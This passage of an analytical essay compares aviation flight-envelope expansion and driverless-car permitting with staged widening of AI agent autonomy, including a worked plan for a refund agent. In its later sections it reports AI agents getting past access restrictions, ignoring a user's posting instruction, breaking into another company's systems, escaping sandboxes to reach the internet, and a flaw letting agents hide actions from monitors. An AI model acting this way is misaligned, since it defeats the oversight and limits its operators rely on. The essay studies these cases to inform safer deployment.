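Indonesia's transport safety committee found in its report on the first MAX accident that the safety assessment Boeing gave the FAA still had the 0.6-degree figure. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. According to the NTSB (2019), Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots would react to an unintended MCAS activation, but had not simulated a faulty sensor, which would also set off the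 stall warning and several other alerts.

The FAA told reporters in 2019 that the change had not triggered another assessment because it didn't affect the most critical phase of flight, which it took to be high-speed cruise. This treats the low-speed condition as milder, but a low Mach number doesn't always mean a small force on the stabilizer. The limit on MCAS's stabilizer movement depended on Mach number, while the force depends on dynamic pressure, which is the same at a given equivalent airspeed whatever the altitude. At 5,000 feet, an equivalent airspeed of 300 knots is only about Mach 0.5, so MCAS could move the stabilizer much farther there than at the same equivalent airspeed at high altitude.

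A Lion Air MAX was flying in roughly those conditions in October 2018 when a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The FAA warned crews and reminded them how to switch off the stabilizer's electric motor, but it set no new limits on where or how the aircraft could fly. Soon after the crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix MCAS, according to the House transportation committee's investigation. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people.

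Regulators then grounded the MAX for about 20 months in the United States. The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once each time the angle rises, and can't move the stabilizer further than the pilot can counter with the control column. A new safety assessment in 2016 that assumed a faulty sensor might well have led to some of these features. Lowering the speed limit, as with the Electra, would have helped less, because the danger came mainly from a false reading, which could occur at any speed.

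### How far back to go

When an aircraft, its condition or its use changes, the program should return to the last step whose evidence doesn't depend on what changed. Weaker engine mounts invalidated the Electra's flutter results at high speed, and flying slower restored a margin. The new version of MCAS invalidated the analysis of what happens when a sensor fails, so Boeing needed to return to the hazard assessment, which comes before any flight test. If an airline switches an aircraft from long routes to short ones, the aircraft makes more flights each year and reaches its limit of validity sooner, even if its structure is unchanged.

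Applying this to every change would be impractical, because airlines replace parts every day. ETOPS guidance asks airlines to submit "substantial" procedural changes for review, and lets each airline agree with its FAA office on what that means. An experienced airline may get more freedom than a new one. This is sensible for routine changes, but it leaves the decision partly to people who want the change to count as small. Numerical triggers would help. On the MAX, a fourfold increase in how far a control surface can move could have automatically required a new assessment. Developers of AI agents must also decide whether a change is substantial when they release a new version of a model.

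This rule also needs monitoring, because people can't review a change they haven't noticed. ETOPS airlines should analyze engine data at least every five days and must track oil consumption, so that they can catch a deteriorating engine before it fails. The Electra's operators had no comparable routine for checking the stiffness of engine mounts.

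## Widening the autonomy of aircraft and cars in steps

An airliner's design changes slowly, so regulators can extend its limits after years of service with nearly the same aircraft. Software that has learned to fly or drive may change overnight. When the US Air Force began letting machine-learned programs fly a fighter in 2022, it dealt with this problem by relying on a separate system that could take over the controls.

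### The safety trips on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 whose computers can make it handle like other aircraft. The Air Force Test Pilot School in California runs it. The Air Force calls the programs that fly it "agents". According to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* (2024), an agent sends commands to a simulated aircraft inside the jet's computers instead of moving the control surfaces directly, and the real jet follows the simulated one.

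The Air Current reports that a system of "safety trips" monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches a limit, the system disengages the agent, stabilizes the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot, who can also switch the agent off at any time. Engineers had proven this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they upgraded the jet in 2022.

Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip, things still look as if they're going badly at first and then slowly improve. The limits therefore have to leave room for the jet to recover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the jet is descending at 400 feet per second when a trip occurs and takes 4 seconds to level off. It loses about 800 feet, so the altitude limit has to be at least that far above the lowest safe height.

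Before the team let an agent fly the F-16, it checked that the jet still reverted to its own flight controls. In Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI* (2023), the school's research director, Chris Cotting, explained that the new computers are independent of those controls and that the team made these checks in early flights after the upgrade.

Gray said every test had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. The FAA's rating would probably be higher because it leaves out mitigations, and an unproven agent in a dogfight is hardly low risk without the trips. The trips had a record of more than 20 years and nobody designed them to get these particular tests approved, so the Air Force's rating is still defensible, though it depends on how good the list of limits is.

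### From simulated opponents to a crewed F-16

Two programs shared the jet. The defense research agency DARPA trained agents for close dogfights, and the Air Force Research Laboratory trained agents to fight opponents too far away to see.

DARPA's agents learned by fighting billions of simulated engagements. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the simulations at first had no rule against overloading the airframe, and the team added one before live flights. The team began those flights only once the agents were routinely safe in simulation.

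In December 2022, the agents flew the real jet against simulated opponents, so misjudging the distance to an opponent could not cause a collision. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 of these flights.

In September 2023, the opponent became a real F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the flights began with defensive maneuvers, then moved to offensive ones, and then to nose-to-nose engagements in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. This order makes sense if the danger is a collision. When the agent defends, the human behind it largely controls the distance and can break off, but when the agent attacks, it controls the distance. In a nose-to-nose engagement, both aircraft close the distance at once.

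The 1,200 miles per hour was probably the combined closing speed. (Air & Space Forces Magazine says the aircraft flew at Mach 2, which is hard to believe of a dogfight.) At that closing speed, they would have covered the 2,000 feet between them in just over a second, which is too short for a safety pilot to have been the main protection. The spacing had to be safe before the aircraft got that close.

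The crew increased, step by step, the agent's freedom to maneuver near something it could hit, rather than speed or load factor, whose limits on an F-16 were well known. The evidence for each step came from the agent's behavior in simulation and in the milder engagements. The team reported no violations of the training rules, which set out safe conduct in practice combat, and Kohler writes that the pilots never used the safety switch during the dogfights.

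That record is encouraging but short. DARPA's program had flown 21 test flights by September 2023. If the true takeover rate were 13 percent of flights, there would still be a 5 percent chance of no takeovers in 21. The software also changed during those flights, so they weren't 21 trials of the same agent. A count of pilot takeovers also leaves out any times a safety system tripped automatically.

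### Clearing new software within hours

Engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of code over the 21 flights. They could load a new agent from a laptop beside the aircraft, and sometimes they could load one after takeoff. The jet also served as its own ground simulator, so they could try a change on the hardware that would fly it.

This speed is reasonable under the rule that a program returns to the last step whose evidence doesn't depend on what changed. A new agent didn't alter the trips, the F-16's flight controls or the strength of the airframe, so the evidence about those still held. The evidence about the agent's judgment carried over less easily, because one version's good behavior in defensive maneuvers is only limited evidence of how its successor will behave in a nose-to-nose pass.

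The flights also showed why simulation alone isn't enough. The DARPA program's manager told Breaking Defense that there were no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". In 2024, the school's commandant said there was no civil or military pathway to certify machine-learning agents for flight-critical systems. The trips made the agents safe enough to test, but that doesn't show the agents were safe to use without them.

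In September 2024, pilots tested a gentler kind of protection on the X-62A. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes software that blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller as the jet nears a limit, instead of disengaging everything. Pilots deliberately tried to push through the limits, and the software passed all 14 test points. This is better evidence that the protection works than flights in which nobody challenged it. But a learned agent might push against the limits in ways a human test pilot wouldn't think of.

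### Real sensors and aircraft without a pilot

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, reported that the X-62A still lacked real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries, and missions other than air combat.

The school moved to real sensor data in April 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an agent used infrared sensor data to intercept a real T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights. Earlier agents had received simulated target data. The new agent also had to cope with the sensor's misses and errors, so this step made the inputs harder to handle while the maneuver stayed fairly simple. Lockheed Martin built the agent, and its announcement does not include the number of failed attempts.

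The U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026) describes a parallel program that month in which the team flew another company's agent and tested stronger rules to keep aircraft within limits set by the user. The next upgrade will add a radar and data links.

These tests prepare for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed fighters meant to fly alongside crewed ones. The first two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. According to Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts*, the Air Force was approaching a possible choice of companies for a second group by August 2026.

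An uncrewed aircraft has no safety pilot to take over when it trips a safety limit. A remote pilot depends on a radio link, so if the link is lost the fallback has to be automatic. *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2026) describes how to test such a system without risking the vehicle. The US Navy wanted to test a device that ends a missile's flight when it strays, so in September 2025 the team put the device in a crewed NASA aircraft and deliberately flew it across virtual boundaries. The device issued its termination command after each crossing and when the team simulated a loss of GPS. The test built confidence in the device's decision to end a flight, but not in what happens to a vehicle after the command. Termination is also a drastic fallback, because it destroys the aircraft.

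### What the military guidance keeps and changes

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends an "iterative, build-up approach" in which testers start with single components, such as a camera and the software that finds targets in its pictures, then test groups of components, then the whole vehicle. If the results of realistic tests don't match the simulations, testers have to find and fix the flaw in the simulation, then repeat the earlier tests. This is similar to the flutter engineers' rule that an unexplained mismatch stops the test program.

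Autonomy changes what testers step through. There may be no physics model that predicts a learned component's output. The guidebook's example is a vehicle that has learned to stop at a certain shade of red instead of at stop signs. Testing it at higher speeds wouldn't reveal this, but a red shopfront might. Weather, terrain, other traffic and an enemy's actions can combine in billions or trillions of ways. Ten conditions with ten settings each make 10 billion combinations. A fighter's 2,187 combinations of stores were also too many to fly, but engineers had a flutter model to rank them.

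The guidebook recommends alternating between breadth and realism. Testers run huge numbers of cheap simulations to find where performance starts to fail, then use the expensive flights to test near that boundary. They learn little from cases in which the system will certainly fail or easily succeed. This resembles planning smaller steps near a predicted flutter speed, except that the boundary may run through situations nobody simulated.

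The guidebook also says that testers need less evidence for certification if the vehicle carries a validated runtime assurance system, which is software that monitors the vehicle and steps in before an unsafe action. The X-62A's safety trips are an example. Accepting less evidence is sound when the monitor can measure the danger, as it can with altitude or load factor limits. The case is weaker for choosing a target, because building a monitor that always recognizes a wrong target would require solving much of the original problem of choosing the right one.

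Javorsek (2022), in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, arrived at a similar test while directing the F-35's operational testing. In his slides, he says build-up works for a P-38, a Second World War fighter, but is "tricky" for an F-35, whose many connected systems behave less predictably. He asks whether a system's outputs can be predicted from physics, if not, whether a rougher model can predict them, and failing that, whether they can at least be bounded. If they can't be bounded, the system needs a redesign or a different test before it flies.

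*Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms* (Livermore and Leonard, 2020), the Air Force's handbook, draws more on pilot training. It argues that testers should judge autonomy task by task, and calls debates over general "levels of autonomy" counterproductive. For example, an aircraft sent to suppress air defenses has to jam radars, refuel in the air and fly in formation, and it could qualify in one of these tasks before the others. The 2025 guidebook adopts this idea as task-based certification, with limited approvals that expand as a trainee pilot's do.

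The handbook recommends the principle "fail fast", while the guidebook warns against a "fail fast" culture and against fixing safety problems only after they occur. The handbook mostly means that developers should get feedback on performance quickly. That is good advice for an aircraft like the X-62A, where a bad agent loses a practice fight, but not where a failure can kill someone.

### California's permits for driverless cars

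Road vehicles have gone through this kind of widening in public. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits in three stages.

| DMV permit | What it allows | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Tests on public roads with a trained person ready to take over | Driver training, insurance, and reports of collisions and takeovers |
| Driverless testing | Tests with nobody at the wheel | Earlier testing under controlled conditions, a remote link, and a plan for dealing with police |
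| Deployment | Use by the public | The company's certification, with supporting test results, that the car is safe in its declared conditions |

A driverless car company declares the roads, speeds and weather in which its cars may drive themselves. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, and they are the closest equivalent to an aircraft's flight envelope. The California Public Utilities Commission issues separate permits for carrying passengers and for charging them fares.

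In the first stage, the person at the wheel has to take over if something goes wrong. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Test pilots behave somewhat differently. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 200 hours of tests of a self-flying light aircraft and found that the pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch during takeoff and landing, and relaxed in cruise. The trust ratings are rough, because five crew members reconstructed them afterwards from recordings. But the pattern shows the weakness of relying on a person to take over. People watch less closely when they feel safe, as they do in a car that has driven well for months.

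Companies have tracked progress with miles per disengagement, the average distance between takeovers. The measure is useful for following one team's progress under consistent rules, but it is a poor criterion for widening autonomy because a nervous driver lowers the figure and an inattentive one raises it.

### Waymo's expansion

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began offering driverless rides to the public in October 2020, in suburbs of Phoenix with wide streets and mostly dry weather. It opened to everyone in San Francisco, which has hills, fog and dense traffic, in June 2024, and in Los Angeles that November. It began taking public riders on freeways in November 2025. In a new city it usually drives first with a specialist at the wheel, then with no one at the wheel and employees as passengers, and finally with the public.

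In 2025, Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano published a comparison of human drivers with the company's cars over 56.7 million driverless miles. They reported 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. These results are strong, though they come from the company's own staff. The comparison covered surface streets, so it was not evidence for the later move to freeways.

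Deaths are harder to measure because they are so rare. Javorsek cites an estimate by the research organization RAND that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to be shown to be as safe as a human driver. The calculation is the same as the one for engine shutdowns, applied to the US rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo's study covered about a fifth of the 275 million miles.

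Moving to a new city also changes several conditions at once. In Austin, where Waymo opened in 2025, its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. The company recalled its software that December, and the school district said some of the incidents had happened after an earlier fix. Total miles were a poor guide to this problem because few of them involved a stopped school bus. One software update can correct a whole fleet, which is a better way to recover from a problem than airlines have, but only if the update works.

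### The Cruise accident

Cruise, owned by General Motors, also widened its service in steps. In June 2022, California's Public Utilities Commission let it charge for driverless rides in parts of San Francisco, using up to 30 cars between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles per hour and not in heavy rain or fog. In August 2023, the commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides throughout the city at all hours. Days later a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while the agency investigated.

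On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled toward the curb to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The Cruise car's fallback was to pull over, which made the accident worse. A safety trip on the X-62A returns the jet to controls that work almost anywhere with enough altitude. A car has no equivalent, because whether it should stop, stay still or move depends on what is around and underneath it. Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2024 that such a fallback is inadequate in complex situations. Cruise had expanded by adding hours, streets and cars, but those steps had not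 led gradually to this situation. A team could have staged it on a closed track with a dummy if someone had listed it as a hazard.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise first showed it video that ended at the initial stop, and the DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded that employees had tried to play all of it over a poor connection and had not pointed out the dragging. In either case, the DMV spent part of those 22 days deciding without knowing about the dragging, which was the most important fact.

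Cruise then stopped driverless service across the United States and recalled the software in 950 cars. In 2024, it paid federal penalties for incomplete and false crash reports, and in December General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. The regulator's means of withdrawing permission got the cars off the road, but it was nearly all or nothing, which can make a regulator hesitate and gives a company more reason to play down an accident.

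In April 2025, the DMV proposed rules that would let it restrict a fleet's size, area, speed or weather without suspending the whole permit. The rules would also require at least 50,000 test miles at each stage for ordinary cars. If a car drove those miles without a crash, a regulator could be 95 percent confident only that it crashes less than about once every 17,000 miles. That much testing is enough to stop a bad system early, but it is weak evidence of whether a system drives as well as a person.

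## Planning the steps for an AI agent

A team that wants to widen an AI agent's autonomy in steps first has to decide which limits to raise. A driverless car company can describe its limits in streets, speeds and weather, but an agent that writes code or answers customers has no ready-made list.

O'Connor's 2023 essay *The Right Stuff for AI* proposed envelope expansion for AI. The envelope would cover both the situations in which people should use an AI and the behavior they should accept from it. Developers could build in limiters that enforce the envelope, or at least alerts that tell an operator when the AI has left it. As in aviation, test results would set the limits for ordinary users. These limits could be tighter than what the system can do, since users may rarely need its full capability, just as pilots rarely need a fighter's Mach 2 top speed.

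O'Connor also gave reasons for caution. An AI's envelope may have many more dimensions than an aircraft's, and it may keep changing if the system keeps learning. The same input can produce different outputs, so an AI can misbehave inside limits that testers have cleared. He didn't know whether AI is inherently hard to analyze, or whether researchers only lack the right instruments and aviation's decades of experience. Software firms tolerate more risk than flight testers, partly because they can repair a program much faster than an airframe. He left the choice of axes and the size of the steps to others.

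### What to raise

Five quantities cover most of what people change when they give an agent more autonomy.

| Axis | Mild end | Demanding end | A possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | One reply | Days of work without a check | Hours, or number of actions |
| Tools and data | Reading one database | Writing to live systems and using the internet | List of permissions |
| Reversibility | Editing a draft | Paying money or deleting records | Time and cost to undo the action |
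| Number of copies | One agent | Thousands at once | Actions per hour |
| Approval | A person approves every action | Nobody approves any | Share of actions a person really checks |

Researchers at the University of Washington published a scale of agent autonomy in 2025 that ranks an agent by its user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The scale is easy to apply but covers only the last row. An agent that sorts old emails gets the same rank as one that moves money if the user only watches both. The Air Force's autonomy handbook favored judging autonomy task by task, which avoids this problem.

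Planners need a finer scale for reversibility than yes or no, and they could borrow the one in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When Anthropic reviewed sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, it rated harm from 0 to 10. A 0 was a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. Deleting rows from a production database was a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code was a 10. A team could clear an agent for actions rated up to 2, then up to 4, and so on.

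The axes affect each other, much as airspeed and load factor do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that kept trying for an hour to get past a restriction on outside access and succeeded, where earlier models had given up. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of working. An agent that stops after 10 attempts gets through about 5 percent of the time, and one that makes 200 attempts gets through about 63 percent. The restriction is the same in both cases but much less effective in the second. A team that lengthens an agent's tasks therefore has to test the agent's access limits again.

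The number of copies can grow without anyone deciding to raise it. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000, according to Fortune (2026). Spending doesn't directly measure the number of copies, since longer tasks also cost more. But a company that clears a model simply for "internal use" clears both levels of use at once. Copies of one model may also share a weakness, so a request that fools one may fool all of them.

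### How much of the approval is real

The share of actions a person is asked to approve is a poor guide to how many that person checks, even though approval looks like the easiest axis to measure. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before it runs a command, and users approve 97 percent of these requests. When it presents a plan for a whole piece of work, they reject 39 percent. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, but people evidently read a plan more closely than the fiftieth command they are asked to approve.

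Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. An automated classifier that reviews each action blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

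The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so the experiment may exaggerate how careless people are. Anthropic also had an interest in promoting the classifier, which it was about to make the default. Still, the gap is too large for either explanation to account for easily. Willison, an independent programmer, accepts that the classifier is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it lets through 11 percent of dangerous commands.

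In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how users had been widening the agent's freedom on their own. According to The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users who had completed roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users. The longest unsupervised runs exceeded 40 minutes, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. By August, a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

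Watching and interrupting can be a reasonable substitute for approving each action, as long as the person is watching and can undo mistakes. The users' confidence is harder to justify, because even after 750 sessions without a serious mistake, a user could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that such mistakes occur in fewer than about 1 session in 250. The sessions also covered whatever tasks the user happened to set, often with several versions of the model.

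Anthropic then moved most of its users along the approval axis at once. From August 14, the classifier replaced manual approval as the default in new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. On October 22, the company announced that it would do the same in most Claude apps the following week. It had tested the classifier for several months and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Anthropic gated this step on stated evidence, but most of that evidence came from coding, and the company made the decision itself.

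### An agent that pays refunds

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads the order and the customer's message, then pays, refuses or passes the request to staff. It fails if it pays a refund the shop didn't owe or refuses one it did. The shop begins with refunds of up to $20, and staff check every decision before any money moves.

After 300 decisions, the staff have found no failures. As with engine shutdowns, the shop can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3 divided by the number of decisions, or about 1 percent.

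A rate of 1 percent sounds low, but the shop receives 10,000 requests a day, and 1 percent of those is 100 failures. To size the step, the team can decide how much it is willing to lose per day and require

N × p × L ≤ B

where N is the number of tasks a day, p is the upper bound on the failure rate, L is the largest loss from one failure and B is the daily budget for losses. Here L is $20, and the shop sets B at $500. (For simplicity, a wrong refusal also counts as a $20 loss.)

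| Clean tasks so far | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at 10,000 tasks | Largest loss a day | Tasks a day within the $500 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 1,000 | $20,000 | 250 |
| 300 | About 1% | 100 | $2,000 | 2,500 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 10 | $200 | 25,000 |

So 300 clean tasks aren't enough for full volume, but 3,000 are. Neither result applies to a $200 refund, or to a dispute that takes the agent two weeks of messages to settle. They may not even apply to every small refund. If only 30 of the 300 requests involved a damaged parcel, the bound on the failure rate for damaged parcels is about 10 percent.

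The bound also assumes that the staff notice every failure. If they notice only a share d, the upper bound becomes about 3 / (d × n), where n is the number of tasks. At the 13.6 percent that Anthropic's testers caught, 300 tasks with no noticed failures give a bound of about 7 percent, or up to 700 failures a day at full volume. Wrong refunds may be easier to spot than dangerous commands, but rather than guess, the shop can measure d by adding known mistakes to the queue and counting how many the staff catch. Flutter engineers face the same problem when a weak shake produces no visible response.

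Requiring a perfect record is stricter than it looks. An agent that fails 0.1 percent of the time has only a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 tasks without a failure. To pass about three times in four, it would need a failure rate of about 0.01 percent, a tenth of the gate's limit. If that is too strict, the shop can decide before the test starts, but not after seeing a failure, to allow one failure and run about 4,750 tasks, which gives the same bound.

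Repeating a test provides less evidence than running the same number of different tests. Before making its classifier the default, Anthropic had a company called Trajectory Labs try prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The testers tried 72 scenarios 10 times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models with the classifier on. Treated as 720 separate trials, that gives an upper bound of about 0.4 percent on the success rate. But if the 10 attempts at each scenario tend to end the same way, there are effectively only 72 trials, and the bound is about 4 percent. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks on an older model, and attacks tuned on the current ones might do better. Customers write the messages that the shop's agent reads, so the shop has to plan for people who tune their attacks this way.

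With those figures, the shop could use a plan like this one, which raises one thing at a time.

| Step | Refund limit | Who approves | Requests a day | Evidence needed to go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | Staff, before every payment | 500 | 300 clean decisions |
| 2 | $20 | Nobody, but payments wait 24 hours while staff check them | 500 | 3,000 clean decisions |
| 3 | $20 | Nobody, and staff check 500 decisions a day during the wait | 10,000 | 30 days, with every stop explained |
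| 4 | $200 | Staff, before every payment above $20 | 10,000, of which 500 are above $20 | 3,000 clean decisions above $20 |
| 5 | $200 | Nobody, with the same wait and checks | As in step 4 | Review before any further change |

The plausible loss is $200 a day at step 3 and $300 a day at step 5, both within the budget. At 2 minutes per decision, checking the 3,000 decisions in step 2 takes 100 hours of staff time, and the checking in step 4 takes another 100.

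Before each step, the team writes down what it expects. It might predict that the agent will refer 6 to 10 percent of requests to staff and that the average refund will be $11 to $13. If the agent then refers only 2 percent, the team should stop and find out why, as flutter engineers would, even if every decision so far looks right. The shop's predictions are weaker than a flutter engineer's because they are based on its own earlier steps, without a physical model.

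Somebody also has to approve each step, and it shouldn't be the team that built the agent. The head of fraud prevention would be a good choice, because that person is responsible for the losses. The evidence could take the form of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In its safety case, the shop would claim that the agent gets fewer than 0.1 percent of refunds up to $20 wrong, set out the 3,000 decisions and the staff's measured catch rate, and list the changes after which the claim would no longer hold.

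### Stopping and going back

The shop can use the same arithmetic to choose its stopping rule. Suppose it returns to step 2 whenever staff find three or more failures in a day's 500 checked decisions. If the true failure rate is 0.1 percent, this happens by chance about once in 70 days. If the rate has risen to 1 percent, there is about an 88 percent chance of this on any given day.

A daily count is too slow if customers discover a trick and share it. At 10,000 requests a day, the agent handles about 417 an hour, worth up to about $8,300. The shop needs an automatic cap on total payments per hour, set slightly above its busiest normal hour. The cap serves the same purpose as the X-62A's safety trips, and it works even if no one understands the trick. The 24-hour wait also protects the shop by leaving time to cancel payments.

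AI companies already use rules of this kind. In Claude Code, if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out a rule for training and testing the company's strongest models. An automated monitor watches for behavior such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and the most serious alerts page its safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

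This rule is useful because teams don't have to prove that something is wrong before they stop, as people effectively had to with the Comet after Elba. Its weaknesses are that it can be slow, since an agent can do a lot in an hour, and that it still depends on people to act. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing, roughly 20 percent as much as OpenAI uses to run the models being monitored.

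How far the shop goes back depends on what has changed, as with an aircraft. If the shop replaces the model behind the agent, the evidence about the old model's decisions no longer applies, so the shop returns to step 1. It can keep the payment cap and the waiting period as they are, because they don't depend on the model. If the shop only raises the refund limit, its evidence about small refunds still applies.

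### Steps in training, and a pledge to stop

The companies that build AI models have also had to plan steps. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sized them by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The company promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months, and to pause if a model became dangerous enough to need safeguards that weren't ready. OpenAI's first draft of a similar policy, that December, called for tests at every doubling. Based on compute alone, a 16-fold increase would require two rounds of tests at Anthropic and four at OpenAI.

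Compute suits this purpose because a company can measure it before it knows anything about the new model. But nobody knew how much danger a fourfold increase could add. The interval also stayed the same as a model approached a dangerous level, whereas flight testers take smaller speed steps near a predicted flutter speed. And compute doesn't change when a company gives a finished model new tools, longer tasks or more copies. The three-month rule covered some of these changes, but a company can make all three in a week.

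*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares several companies' policies. These written policies contain gates, since they set out when to test and under what conditions to halt development. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the pledge to pause. An AI company that stops alone falls behind competitors that continue. Aircraft manufacturers are also under schedule pressure, but a regulator holds their competitors to the same certification rules.

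### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's handling of its long-running model in 2026 closely resembled a flight test build-up. The company gave its own staff limited access under monitoring, and the model did things that earlier tests hadn't covered. In one case, its user had told it to post results only in the company's chat, but it published them on the public site GitHub, as the benchmark's instructions asked. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because a harmful sequence can consist of steps that each look harmless.

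OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier cases with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. The company judged the missed actions to be low in severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, in July, reported no serious circumvention since.

The order is right, but the evidence for continuing is weaker than a flight test team would want. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. It did no harm only because it timed out. The FAA asks flight test teams to report events like that. OpenAI also notes that the model doesn't always repeat the same behavior in a replay. If it misbehaves in 30 percent of attempts at a task, there is a 17 percent chance that five replays will all show no misbehavior.

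Larger pauses followed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers where they could execute code or use internet-connected tools, then cleared each workload individually. On August 7 it announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

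On August 18 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause, for the latest models it meant to deploy, in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. It also kept its largest planned run on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused parts of development over safety. OpenAI stressed that it hadn't paused all research, training or products.

OpenAI first ran smaller training jobs to check the models' behavior and the safeguards, then restarted the large run on August 28, once new requirements were in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one test that came directly from the July break-in. Models worked on very hard tasks near decoy targets that offered a way to cheat. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went for the decoys in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI planned to release Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities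 to a small group of testers before opening them to more people who defend systems. This applies the build-up approach to the number and type of users, which is sensible when the danger is misuse.

In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet. The company repaired the flaws and resumed training on October 1 with internet access barred. It reported finding no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort. Press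 reports in September also said that OpenAI had withheld a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, over safety concerns.

On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, published weaknesses they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. The 30-minute stopping rule depends on the monitor seeing the activity, so a gap like this would disable it too.

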